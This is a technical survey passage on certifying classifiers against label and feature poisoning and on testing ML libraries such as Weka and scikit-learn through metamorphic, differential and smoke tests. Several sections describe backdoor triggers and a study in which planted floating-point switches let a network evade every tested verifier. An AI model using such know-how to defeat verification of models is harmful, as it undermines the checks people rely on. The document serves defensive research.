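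The program needs a variable for every pair of labelled records, or 90,000 for 300 records, and solving it is NP-hard in the worst case. It is practical for a few hundred records. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a similar program for attacks that change the features of training records instead of their labels. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that its certificates are not exact.

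In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (April 2026), Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues found a much easier special case. Training limits the weight of each record to at most C. If the absolute kernel values between each record and all the training records add up to at most 1/C, training gives every record the maximum weight C, whatever the labels are. For example, if the largest of these sums is 5,000, C must be at most 0.0002 for the condition to hold.

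The labels then no longer affect the weights, and the classifier becomes a weighted vote. Each training record counts toward its own label in proportion to its kernel value with the input. Suppose five records contribute 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2 to the score of the winning class, for a total of 1.4. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its contribution. The most harmful flip lowers the total to 0.4 and the next lowers it to −0.4, so no single flip can change the prediction, but two can. Sorting the contributions gives the exact number of flips needed, just as sorting the drops does for changed features in naive Bayes.

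Mohgaonkar and colleagues extended the method to several classes. On CIFAR-10, the extended version certified some correct answers against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training data. An earlier method based on voting among separately trained classifiers certified none against more than 500.

A very small C may lower accuracy, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy stayed competitive on CIFAR-10. It also removes most of what distinguishes support vector machines, because training no longer decides which records matter. Mohgaonkar and colleagues note that the resulting machine can be seen as a weighted nearest-neighbour classifier, which explains why the proof is so easy.

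They also used their certificates to improve the guarantees for ensembles trained on separate parts of the data. Earlier guarantees assumed that a single flipped label could change any member's vote. Counting how many flips each member tolerates showed that fewer, larger parts may be better. With kernel regression, which fits the labels by penalized least squares, half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images were safe against 219 flips with 10 parts, but 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the figure fell from 356 flips with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200.

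### What this proves about neural networks

The certificates for support vector machines also apply to some neural networks. They carry over through the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly a network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in its weights. As the layers get wider, this kernel changes less during training. In the limit of infinite width, training the network with the loss function of a support vector machine gives the same classifier as a support vector machine with this kernel. A certificate for the support vector machine therefore also holds for the infinitely wide network, without retraining it for each set of labels.

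Sabanayagam and colleagues used this link to study graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as people in a social network. Usually only a few nodes have labels, so the slow exact method is feasible. On a small graph of karate club members, flipping a single label could reduce one network's accuracy by 50%. A version without ReLUs was considerably more robust.

Real networks have a finite width w. Their outputs differ from those of the support vector machine by at most a constant times ln(w)/√w, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The possible difference shrinks slowly, since ln(w)/√w is about 0.22 for w = 1,000 and 0.014 for w = 1,000,000. If the machine's lead under the worst set of labels is smaller than this difference, the real network might still change its answer. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore call their certificates exact only in the limit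 of infinite width.

The certified networks were also simple. For CIFAR-10, a separate pretrained network extracted features from the images. The certified network had one hidden layer and no nonlinear activation, so its output was a linear function of those features. A classifier of finite width was certified with a different method, which bounds every possible training step. This method gave looser guarantees and took so much computation that it was tested only on CIFAR-10 with a few parts.

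### Altered cells in naive Bayes

*Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data*, by Bian, Ouyang and colleagues, considers training tables in which individual entries, called cells, may be missing or altered. It assumes that the labels are correct and that no records are added or removed.

If cells are missing, a class's product is lowest when none of its missing cells match the input and highest when all of them do. The prediction is safe exactly when the predicted class's lowest product is greater than every other class's highest. This comparison gives a tight bound because each class's product depends only on its own records, so both extremes can occur in the same dataset. Elsewhere, as in interval arithmetic, comparing extremes often makes the bound too loose.

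In one of their examples, there are four records of class A and five of class B, with two features. In the worst case for A, three of its four records match the input on the first feature and two on the second, while for B the numbers are three and one out of five. The products are

A: 4/9 · 3/4 · 2/4 = 0.167

B: 5/9 · 3/5 · 1/5 = 0.067.

A therefore wins however the missing cells are filled in.

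Now suppose these are the actual counts and an attacker can alter cells. The most effective change always affects the smallest count in a product. Lowering A's smallest count from 2 to 1 halves its product to 0.083, which is still above B's 0.067. Lowering it again makes the product zero. Raising B's smallest count from 1 to 3 also takes two changes and increases its product to 0.2. The answer therefore stays the same if one cell is altered but can change if two are. Bian and colleagues prove that an attacker never needs to combine lowering A's counts with raising B's, so checking each strategy separately gives the exact number of changes needed.

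The example also shows a weakness of plain frequency estimates. If only one record of the winning class has the input's value for some feature, changing that record's value reduces the class's product to zero. Adding a small constant to every count would prevent this, but it would also change the formulas in the proof.

Finding the fewest cells an attacker must alter to make several answers unsafe at once is NP-complete with three or more features, because one altered cell may affect many inputs. Bian and colleagues tested their algorithms on ten datasets, dividing each continuous feature into five ranges. With 20% to 80% of the cells missing, their check for 16 inputs was up to about 20 times faster than an earlier exact method. Their main experiments measured running times and how many cells an attacker must alter, not the share of answers they could certify.

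### Three learners, different guarantees

| Learner | Changes covered | Strength | Computation for one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours, fixed k | any change to n records | exact for replacements and changed labels | finding the neighbours and counting votes |
| k-nearest neighbours, k from cross-validation | removals | exact if the search finishes | 4 to 558 seconds on average |
| Support vector machine, any C | changed labels | exact | practical for a few hundred records |
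| Support vector machine, very small C | changed labels | exact | sorting the records' contributions |
| Naive Bayes | missing or altered cells | exact | one pass through the data |

The guarantee for nearest neighbours is the broadest because it covers every kind of change to a record. The naive Bayes method does not cover changed labels. Relabelling a record would move it to another class and alter every factor in both products, so the two extremes would no longer be independent.

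The unit of change also differs between classifiers. Rewriting one record with 20 features is one change for nearest neighbours but up to 20 altered cells for naive Bayes. In every case, the user has to decide how many changes to guard against, and the certificate gives no evidence of how many have occurred.

These certificates also assume that the input stays the same. In a backdoor attack, the attacker poisons the training data so that a mark on an input, such as a small white square, triggers a chosen answer. Jia, Liu and colleagues certified test images that already carried such a square, and the results were similar to those for unmarked images. Each certificate covers one marked image, so a different mark would need a new certificate.

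## How are the programs that implement classical learners tested?

A certificate proves something about a mathematical model, not about the program that computes the predictions. For example, a nearest-neighbour program with a fault in its distance formula will find the wrong records, and the certificates for nearest neighbours will not apply to its answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that a fault in a machine-learning system may lie in the data, in the code a developer writes to train the model, or in the library this code calls.

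Faults in a trained model and faults in a library need different tests. In *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu and Bayley (2021) test trained models by searching for pairs of inputs that are close together but get different classes. Such a pair can be found by starting with two inputs in different classes and repeatedly replacing one of them with their midpoint, so that the two classes still differ. Ten steps reduce a distance of 1 to less than 0.001. The pairs show where the borders between classes are, and a person can judge whether those borders make sense. But a border in a strange place doesn't show whether the fault is in the data or the library.

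One could test the library by training it on random data and checking its predictions, but this requires a test oracle, such as a second program already known to be correct.

### Relations between two runs

Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing two runs of the same program. Suppose a typing error makes a nearest-neighbour program use only the last feature's squared difference instead of adding them all. The input is (0, 0), and the stored points are (1, 2) with class A and (4, 1) with class B. The class A point is nearer, but the program compares only the squared differences in the second feature, 4 and 1, and returns B.

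A tester can expose the fault without knowing the right answer. Swapping the two features turns the stored points into (2, 1) and (1, 4). The program now compares 1 with 4 and answers A. The order of the features should not matter, so the program must be wrong.

Xie, Ho and colleagues defined 11 such relations in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (2010). For each, they asked whether a correct program must obey it or users would merely expect it to. The table shows four of their relations and adds one about duplicating a single record.

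| Change to the data | k-nearest neighbours | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder the features | answer must stay the same | answer must stay the same |
| Rename the classes | may change if there was a tie | must stay the same, apart from the new name |
| Duplicate every record of the predicted class | must stay the same | must stay the same |
| Duplicate one record of the predicted class | must stay the same | may change |
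| Remove all records of another class | may change | must stay the same |

With k = 7, suppose three neighbours have class A, two have B and two have C, so the classifier predicts A. If the tester removes all records of class B, the next two nearest records replace the two B neighbours. If both have class C, then C wins by 4 to 3. In naive Bayes, removing a class other than the predicted one leaves the feature probabilities of the remaining classes unchanged and raises all their class probabilities by the same factor, so the prediction stays the same.

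Duplicating one training record can change a naive Bayes classifier's prediction because the record's feature values may differ from those of the input being classified. Suppose class A has three records, two that match the input on both features and one that matches on neither. Class B has five records, two of which match on the first feature and three on the second. Multiplying each class's prior probability by its feature likelihoods gives 0.167 for A and 0.150 for B. Duplicating A's non-matching record changes these values to 0.111 and 0.133, so the prediction changes from A to B.

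These relations are easy to get slightly wrong. Xie and colleagues state that multiplying any subset of features by a constant, or adding a constant to them, should not change the answer. For nearest neighbours, their proof works only if the same change applies to every feature. If the stored points are (1, 0) and (0, 2), the first is nearer to (0, 0), but tripling only the first feature makes the second nearer. They also could not prove that a naive Bayes classifier's answer stays the same after adding the input to the training data with its predicted label. The answer does stay the same if training chooses the probabilities that make the training records most likely, because refitting to one more record never makes that record less likely.

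### What the relations revealed in Weka

Xie and colleagues tested version 3.5.7 of Weka, a popular machine-learning library written in Java, on random data with four features and three classes. Its nearest-neighbour program satisfied every relation that must hold but broke four that are only expected to hold, mostly because of ties, which Weka settles by taking the first class in the list.

The naive Bayes program broke four relations that must hold. One cause was that Weka rounds each feature to a multiple of the average gap between its distinct values. If the training values are 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10, the average gap is 2.67, and the values become 2.67, 5.33, 8, 8 and 10.67. An input of 6 becomes 5.33. Adding 1 to all the data should not affect the prediction. The training values still round to the same five numbers, but the input is now 7, which rounds to 8. Converting temperatures from Celsius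 to Fahrenheit could therefore change a prediction.

Another cause was that Weka adds 1 to the number of records in each class before it estimates how common the class is. With eight records and six possible classes, a class with no records gets a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. On small datasets, Weka sometimes predicted a class that never occurred in the training data.

Xie and colleagues call these defects. The term fits the predictions of absent classes, but adding a constant to counts is standard practice, and the rounding was deliberate. They also count a naive Bayes violation caused by a tie as a defect, though they don't do so for ties in nearest neighbours. A violated relation shows that the program differs from the textbook formula, but a person still has to decide whether the difference is a mistake.

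### How many seeded faults do the relations catch?

To measure how well the relations detect faults, Xie and colleagues made small random changes to Weka's code, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. They discarded changes that stopped the program from compiling or running, which left 24 faulty versions of nearest neighbours and 26 of naive Bayes. With 300 random inputs, the relations detected 19 of the nearest-neighbour faults and 20 of the naive Bayes faults. Seven of the 11 missed faults had no effect under the settings used in the tests.

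How many faults a relation catches depends on the program. Rescaling the features caught none of the nearest-neighbour faults but 18 of the naive Bayes faults, more than any other relation.

Faulty code could still be highly accurate. The distance error from the example above, one of the seeded faults, raised the cross-validation error rate on an easy simulated dataset only from 0.06% to 1.55%. Reordering the features exposed it in about 8% of the tests. Five faulty versions of naive Bayes had the same error rate as the original, 0.07%, but the relations exposed all five.

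A larger experiment detected a much smaller share of faults. Saha and Kanewala (2019), in *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, seeded 709 faults in the same version of Weka's nearest-neighbour program, all in code that the tests executed. The 11 relations detected 105 of them (14.8%). Saha and Kanewala suggest that the earlier study used too narrow a selection of faults.

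The number of inputs may also affect whether testing finds a fault. Saha and Kanewala used ten random datasets per relation in the experiments for which they give a number. If a fault breaks a relation on 2% of inputs, ten inputs have an 18% chance of exposing it, while 300 are almost certain to expose it.

The 14.8% is also hard to reconcile with their other results. They generated 609 of the faults with one tool and 100 with another. In a separate comparison, the relations detected 35.1% of the 100, so the 14.8% implies about 70 detected faults among the 609, or 11%. But in a random sample of 100 from the 609, the relations detected 43.6%. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, so the figures probably do not all measure the same thing. The detection rate for nearest neighbours could be from about 15% to 80%, depending on the faults and the inputs.

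Running every metamorphic relation can take a long time because many require retraining the model. Srinivasan and Kanewala (2022), in *Data Diversity based Metamorphic Relation Prioritization*, start with the relations that change the data most. They measure the change in several ways, for example by how many outliers appear or disappear. For Weka's nearest neighbours, the best order reduced the average time to detect a fault from 12,562 to 8,911 seconds in one test and from 7,508 to 6,148 in another. For naive Bayes, the first relation in the new order caught about 40% more faults than a randomly chosen one, but after five relations the order no longer made a difference.

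Sherin, Khan and Iqbal (2019), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs*, reviewed 37 papers and found that metamorphic testing was the most popular technique. They also concluded that there was too little evidence to compare how effective the techniques were.

### Comparing four libraries

Differential testing runs two implementations of the same algorithm on the same data and treats any disagreement as a possible fault. It has found errors in deep-learning libraries, where users specify the whole network and training procedure and so can make them the same in both libraries. In *Differential testing for machine learning*, Herbold and Tunkel (2022) investigated whether it also works for older methods. They compared Weka with scikit-learn (a Python library), Spark MLlib (a library for very large datasets) and Caret (a common interface to many packages in the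 R language).

All four offer naive Bayes and support vector machines, and all but Spark MLlib offer nearest neighbours. Finding settings that should make two programs behave identically was difficult. The default settings never matched across all the implementations of an algorithm, and some choices were hidden in the code. Settings with the same purpose could also have different meanings. For one kind of logistic regression, most implementations took a penalty α, but one in scikit-learn took 1/(2α). Herbold and Tunkel found no matching settings for decision trees.

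One study identified 87 pairs of implementations that should agree, according to their documentation. It ran each pair on four small datasets: one with a clear rule, one with random labels, one about breast cancer and one about wine. Comparing predictions on the training and test halves of each dataset gave 87 · 4 · 2 = 696 comparisons. Only 432 of these could include scores, because some programs return only a class.

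| Output | Comparisons | At least one difference | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted classes | 696 | 457 (65.6%) | 67 (9.6%) |
| Scores | 432 | 313 (72.4%) | 141 (32.6%) |

Scores counted as different only if they differed by at least 0.001. Herbold and Tunkel estimate that chance explains about half of the significant differences in classes, since their test gives a false alarm in up to 5% of cases. This estimate is probably too high, because a third of the comparisons showed no difference at all and so could not have produced false alarms.

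The results for the three learners show no consistent culprit.

| Learner | Predicted classes | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, normal distributions | equal or nearly equal; Weka differs slightly | usually different, never significantly |
| Naive Bayes, counts | equal, except that scikit-learn sometimes differs on one input | equal, apart from tiny differences near 0.5 |
| Support vector machine, linear | never all equal; Spark MLlib differs significantly on two datasets | none |
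| Support vector machine, polynomial kernel | scikit-learn and Weka equal; Caret differs significantly on one dataset | none |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | scikit-learn and Weka equal; Caret differs, almost always significantly | none |
| k-nearest neighbours | equal or nearly equal | Weka differs significantly, except on the wine data |

Disagreements were larger for a third version of naive Bayes, which estimates the shape of each distribution from the data. Weka's predicted classes differed significantly from Caret's on about half the datasets.

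Herbold and Tunkel could not tell which of these differences were faults. Differences can also arise because a published algorithm leaves details open, a library has undocumented settings, or programmers rearrange a calculation to make it faster or more stable. The differences between linear support vector machines are the most surprising, because the best solution is mathematically defined, yet no two implementations gave exactly the same results. Finding the causes would require knowing each library's code almost as well as its main developers do.

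Some of the differences may come from behaviours that Xie and colleagues found in Weka years earlier. Rounding could explain why Weka's naive Bayes classes differ slightly. In nearest neighbours, the old version of Weka started each class's vote count at one divided by the number of training records, instead of at zero. With 100 training records, two classes and k = 3, a unanimous vote would score 3.01/3.02 = 0.997 instead of 1. The significance test for scores compares their distributions, so it could treat a change from many 1s to many 0.997s as a large difference, even though every predicted class is the same. The starting count would not explain the results on the wine data, where Caret's scores matched Weka's but not scikit-learn's.

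Herbold and Tunkel conclude that developers who know their own program well might still use differential testing if they look only for significant differences in classes. But this test can be too lenient. Their description suggests that it compares how often each program predicts each class. If so, two programs could disagree on every one of 100 inputs and still pass if each assigned 50 inputs to each class.

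### Tests that only look for crashes

A smoke test checks only whether a program runs without crashing, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct output. In *Smoke Testing for Machine Learning*, Herbold and Haar (2020) designed 22 such tests for classifiers. Each test trains a classifier on valid but often awkward data, such as features that are all zero or records that all belong to one class, and then uses it to make predictions. Similar tests cover programs that group unlabelled records.

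A learner's settings also matter, because they determine which parts of its code run. Trying every combination would take too long. One of scikit-learn's support vector machines has 864 combinations even with only a few values per setting. Herbold and Haar change one setting at a time and keep the others at their defaults, which leaves 29 combinations. Without varying the settings, they could have missed six of the 11 bugs they found.

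Five of the bugs were in Weka, five in scikit-learn and one in Spark MLlib. Only four of the 22 tests found any, and one of those four found eight of the 11. That test uses values up to 1.7 · 10^308, close to the largest number that standard arithmetic can represent. Adding two such numbers can give infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives an undefined result. Weka's support vector machine crashed for this reason while rescaling the features to a common mean and spread.

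Two naive Bayes programs in scikit-learn crashed when all the training records had the same class, but only if the user had turned off the option to estimate how common each class is. The tests found no bug in the nearest-neighbour classifiers.

Ordinary data rarely contain such values, but an attacker could insert them to shut down a service. Two of the bugs could use up all the memory on a machine and crash other programs too. The scikit-learn developers soon fixed three of the bugs, while the Spark MLlib developers decided not to fix theirs.

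Most of the tests are fast enough for a developer to run after every change. The full set took 93 hours, but a single test with 10,000 categories per feature took 79 of those hours and found no problems.

### Stating a property and generating the inputs

In property-based testing, a tester writes a property, and a tool generates random inputs to find one that violates it. The property may concern a single run, such as that the class probabilities add up to 1, or several runs, as in metamorphic testing.

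One useful property is balanced use of the training data: what the program learns should not depend on the order of the records or on the order or names of the features. A correct nearest-neighbour program may still fail a test for this. If two stored points are equally far from the input and only one can be among the k nearest, the program may take whichever comes first in the file.

Monotonicity is a property of the trained model. To test it for loan decisions, the tester generates random applicants, raises only their income and checks that no approval turns into a refusal. This is easier than the proofs for Bayesian networks and works with any classifier, but it can miss rare violations. A violation does not necessarily mean the library has a bug, because a correct program can learn such a pattern from unusual or mislabelled records.

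Language models can write many such tests from a library's documentation, but someone still has to check which properties must hold. A test based on the rule about rescaling any subset of features would report a fault in a correct nearest-neighbour program, even though the rule sounds reasonable and comes from a published list.

### Which method finds which fault?

The methods can be compared on a few specific faults. The entries follow from how each method works, assuming the metamorphic and differential tests use ordinary data.

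| Fault | Smoke test | Metamorphic test | Differential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine crashes on huge values | found | missed | missed |
| Distance uses only the last feature | missed | found | found |
| Naive Bayes rounds the features | missed | found | shows a difference, but not which program is right |
| Nearest neighbours uses L1 instead of straight-line distance | missed | missed | found |
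| Both libraries make the same mistake | missed, unless it causes a crash | found only if it breaks a relation | missed |
| Training records have wrong labels | missed | missed | missed |

A nearest-neighbour program that mistakenly uses L1 distance instead of straight-line distance can obey all 11 relations by Xie and colleagues. Both distances stay the same when the features are reordered, and both scale in proportion when every feature is multiplied by the same factor. Metamorphic testing can therefore show that a program is inconsistent, but not that it computes the intended formula. Differential testing can reveal the wrong formula if the library used for comparison has the right one.

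None of the three methods detects wrong labels, because these are not a fault in the library. A monotonicity test or a search for the model's decision boundaries might reveal their effects, but only if someone knows how a sensible model should behave.

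## What is needed besides a verifier for each model?

A verifier can only prove a precisely stated property. Its developers also need test problems that other tools can read, and its users need to know whether the proof holds for the program they run. Since building a verifier takes work, it is worth first asking whether a method that works for every classifier would be enough.

### What should hold for a patient record?

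Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk from age, blood pressure, creatinine (a blood value that rises when the kidneys fail), sex and smoking status. An L∞ ball with ε = 1 lets each number change by up to 1. One more year of age or unit of blood pressure hardly matters. But if the laboratory reports creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, a normal value of 1.1 may become 2.1, which suggests serious kidney disease. In micromoles per litre, the same patient's value is 97, and a change to 98 is medically insignificant.

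Scaling every feature to run from 0 to 1 removes the units, but the permitted change then depends on the most extreme patients in the data. A single record with ten times the usual maximum would make it roughly ten times larger. A better specification gives each measurement its own tolerance, for example the error of the instrument, and keeps the categories fixed:

|x′_i − x_i| ≤ ε_i for each measurement i, and x′_j = x_j for each category j.

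If the record also contains weight, height and body mass index, the specification needs the equation that links them. Otherwise a counterexample may describe a patient who cannot exist.

Time series have a different problem. Suppose a heart monitor records 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, and the same beat arrives one step later as 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. A doctor would see almost no difference, but the L∞ distance is 1, the full height of the beat. A ball also includes errors that jump between ε and −ε at every step, whereas many sensors drift slowly. A limit on how fast the error δ_t may change excludes these jumps:

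|δ_t| ≤ ε and |δ_t − δ_{t−1}| ≤ γ.

Other useful properties do not start from one given input. In the first two formulas below, f is a risk score, and in the third, a decision.

- Monotonicity: if x_i ≤ x′_i and all other features are equal, then f(x) ≤ f(x′).
- Bounded change over time: if |x_{t+1} − x_t| ≤ d, then |f(x_1, …, x_{t+1}) − f(x_1, …, x_t)| ≤ c.
- Individual fairness: if x and x′ differ only in protected features such as sex, then f(x) = f(x′).

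A person who knows the subject has to check each formula. Risk should not be monotone in blood pressure, for instance, because very low pressure is dangerous too. Fairness becomes impossible to satisfy if the rule also covers small differences in other features. When features vary continuously, a chain of small steps connects any two people, so a classifier that kept the same label at every step would give everyone the same label. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, use a general formula that permits a small difference in the output:

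if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ.

If f returns a score, the score can then change gradually from one person to the next.

The Collins Aerospace benchmark, on predicting how long an aircraft component will last, shows what a specification for sensor data can look like. According to Ladner and colleagues, its robustness properties allow 2 to 16 inputs to change by 5% to 40%. Other properties require monotonicity for shifts of 5% to 20%, and a third group requires the prediction to stay in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges.

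### Two copies of one model

Checking monotonicity or fairness means comparing two runs of the same model, so users of the competition's old format had to merge two copies of the network into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) point out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a verifier then cannot share bounds between the copies, and that the merged file is not the one that runs in practice.

In the new format, a query can declare a network with input A and output B, and then a second network, marked as equal to the first, with input C and output D. To check that a risk score never falls as feature 2 rises, the query asks for values with

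A_2 ≤ C_2, A_j = C_j for every other j, and B > D.

If no such values exist, the score is monotone in that feature.

The new format could in principle work for other models. Roy and colleagues define it for any model format that specifies its number types, how it stores arrays, and which function each model computes. A format for storing naive Bayes probability tables or training examples could meet these conditions. ONNX, the file format for the competition's networks, already has standard operators for LSTMs, support vector machines and tree ensembles.

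A shared collection of trained models and properties would be more useful than another format, because it would let readers compare the percentages from different papers.

### What decision trees have that the others lack

Decision-tree ensembles are a useful comparison because they are not neural networks either, yet researchers have built a series of verifiers for them. A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests, such as "is feature 3 above 0.5?", until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. Each leaf covers a box of inputs. For a single tree, the robustness radius is the distance from the input to the nearest box with a different label, so a verifier can find it by going through the leaves once.

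An ensemble combines many trees, either by adding their scores (a boosted ensemble) or by taking a vote among them (a random forest). An input then lies in one box per tree, and the number of possible combinations of boxes can grow exponentially. Exact verification is NP-hard but still often practical. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) computed exact radii on nine datasets with a solver for linear constraints and whole-number variables. Another method gave lower bounds close to the exact values and was up to about 3,000 times faster on large models. According to *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025), exact verification takes a lot of computation for decision trees but is generally possible, unlike for state-of-the-art neural networks.

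Training can make verification easier. Suppose one tree splits feature 1 at 0.3, another splits it at 0.7, and an attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1. No input is within 0.1 of both thresholds, so a change to feature 1 can affect at most one of the trees. If this is true of every feature and every pair of trees, the worst cases for the individual trees cannot conflict, and a verifier can add them up, much as it adds up the drops in naive Bayes. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) trains ensembles whose thresholds are spaced this way. Verifying 500 pictures from Fashion-MNIST took 4 seconds, compared with 3,448 seconds for an earlier verifier, SILVA.

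Later work on trees has gone beyond robustness. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) handles several kinds of question and found that smaller ensembles with shallower trees are easier to verify. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) examines how sensitive an ensemble is to changes in chosen features, which is closely related to fairness.

It probably helped that the 2019 code works with models from XGBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, and that faster methods can be compared with an exact solver. Support vector machines and nearest neighbours could have the same advantages. Exact methods for support vector machines with linear kernels and for nearest neighbours with k = 1 could supply the correct answers for a first set of benchmarks.

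### When rounding breaks a proof

Even the exact radius of a linear support vector machine can be computed wrongly, because a computer rounds the weights, the score and the result. If the computed radius is slightly too large, an input just inside it may already be across the boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for such inputs in two settings, which differ in how they compute the size of a change. In the setting that is easier for the attacker, the search broke certificates for up to 23% of MNIST images with a linear support vector machine and up to 15% with a neural network.

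A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by always rounding in the safe direction, as SAVer does. But the program that runs the model may add numbers in a different order from the verifier, which can change the result. In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, computing 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 from left to right gives 0, because the computer cannot store 2^53 + 1 exactly. Computing 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The order depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed at once.

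In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built such sums into a digit classifier as hidden switches. On a graphics processor, one of their networks classified 98.11% of the test digits correctly when it processed ten at a time, but only 0.11% when it processed them one by one. They then tried ten set-ups of well-known verifiers. All ten missed both a switch that depended on the precision of the arithmetic and the hardest of three that depended on the order of addition.

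Someone has to plant these switches deliberately, so the experiment does not show how often a network trained without tampering violates its certificate. The hardest switch did not activate in any of the eight environments Szász and colleagues tried. The result still matters to anyone who downloads a model from an untrusted source. The researchers suggest fixing the precision and the order of operations in the deployed program and having the verifier follow the same order. Support vector machines, nearest neighbours and naive Bayes also add up long lists of numbers, so the advice applies to them too.

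The competition has had a similar problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples whose inputs slightly exceeded the allowed limits, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to meet the limits exactly. A counterexample whose output misses by at most 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts as evidence against a tool that reports a proof.

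### A certifier with its own proof

The program that computes a certificate may also contain ordinary bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found two in a published certifier by Leino and colleagues. The certifier bounds how much each layer can amplify a change and multiplies the bounds. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10^−9 to a vector's length before dividing the vector by the sum. If the length is only 10^−10, the result is one eleventh as long as it should be, and the certifier underestimates the amplification.

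To exploit this, Tobler and colleagues repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of a digit classifier and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's answers essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test digits were both correctly classified and robust to L2 changes of up to 1.58. Attacks succeeded on 8,682 of the digits it had certified. The second bug made the certifier approve any output in which all classes had the same score, even though a tiny change in the scores can change which class wins.

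Their own certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language whose tool checks a proof that the code meets its specification. It computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. On a network with eight layers of 128 neurons, it certified 95.74% of the test digits for changes of up to 0.3, only 0.02 percentage points less than the unverified program. Attacks showed that the true share was at most 1.72 points higher. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for one that classifies small colour photographs, but a user does this only once per network. Certifying each output then takes about 8 milliseconds.

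The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. It also treats the network as a function of real numbers, so the switches of Szász and colleagues remain a problem. For a linear support vector machine or a single-nearest-neighbour classifier, the certificate is a much shorter calculation, and a verified program for it should take far less work.

### Scaling, filtering and tokenising

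Most programs transform the data before the model receives it, and a certificate for the transformed data may mean something different for the original.

Suppose a hospital's program subtracts 130 from each blood pressure and divides by 20. A certificate for changes of up to 0.1 in the scaled value covers changes of up to 2 units in the original blood pressure. If the hospital later recomputes the two constants from new patients, the model receives a different number for the same blood pressure, and the old certificate may no longer apply.

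Filtering can magnify changes to a recording. Speech software often subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample to emphasize high frequencies. If every sample may change by up to ε, a filtered value may change by up to 1.97ε. A certificate for changes of up to 0.01 after the filter therefore covers changes of only about 0.005 in the recording. Prover includes the signal processing in the proof, so its certificates apply to changes in the recording itself.

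Text is the hardest case because a small edit can change how the tokeniser splits it into units, which may be words or parts of words. A typing error such as "flim" for "film" can turn one unit into two, which shifts the later units just as an inserted word would. The verifier has to start from the edited text and account for every way the tokeniser might split it.

### Certifying by adding noise

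Randomised smoothing avoids such analysis by treating the whole program, including the preprocessing, as a black box. It classifies many noisy copies of the input and returns the most common label. *RS-Del* creates the noisy copies by random deletions.

For numbers, the usual noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose the winning label gets a share p of the votes, and an attacker moves the input by a distance r. In the worst case, all the noisy inputs with other labels lie on the side towards which the attacker moves, behind a flat boundary. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, give the resulting bound, which is equivalent to

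new share ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The label keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this radius is 0.64. The formula does not depend on the kind of classifier.

The guarantee covers the noisy vote, not the original model. Suppose a one-neighbour classifier has a single mislabelled training point, which creates a small region with the wrong label. For an input in that region, noise may move most of the sampled copies outside it, so the smoothed classifier answers correctly and gets a certificate while the original classifier is still wrong. The certificate is useful only if the developer deploys the noisy vote, and the noise may lower accuracy on unaltered inputs.

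Nobody can compute p exactly, so a program estimates it by sampling. For σ = 0.5, if all 100 noisy runs agree, the radius is 0.75 with 99.9% confidence. The radius rises to 1.35 with 1,950 unanimous runs, but only to 1.69 with 19,500.

Zargarbashi and colleagues used 2,000 runs per photograph, 50 to choose the label and 1,950 for the certificate. The smoothed classifier was provably correct on 56.1% of the photographs for L2 changes of up to 0.14. If a change of that size is spread evenly over an image's roughly 150,000 pixel values, which range from 0 to 1, each value changes by less than a tenth of one brightness level.

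The substitute needs fewer runs, one for the certificate or 51 including the choice of label. But it only limits how often it certifies an input whose label an attacker has changed, here to 5% on average over future inputs, so any particular certificate may be wrong. It certified 56.1% of the photographs, whether or not it labelled them correctly, compared with 70.1% for ordinary smoothing.

Tables with yes-or-no features need a different kind of noise. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) describes noise that flips zeros and ones with different probabilities, so that a table of mostly zeros stays that way. The guarantee then covers attacks that flip up to a set number of zeros and a set number of ones. A patient record that mixes measurements and categories would need both kinds of noise.

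### When is a special verifier worth building?

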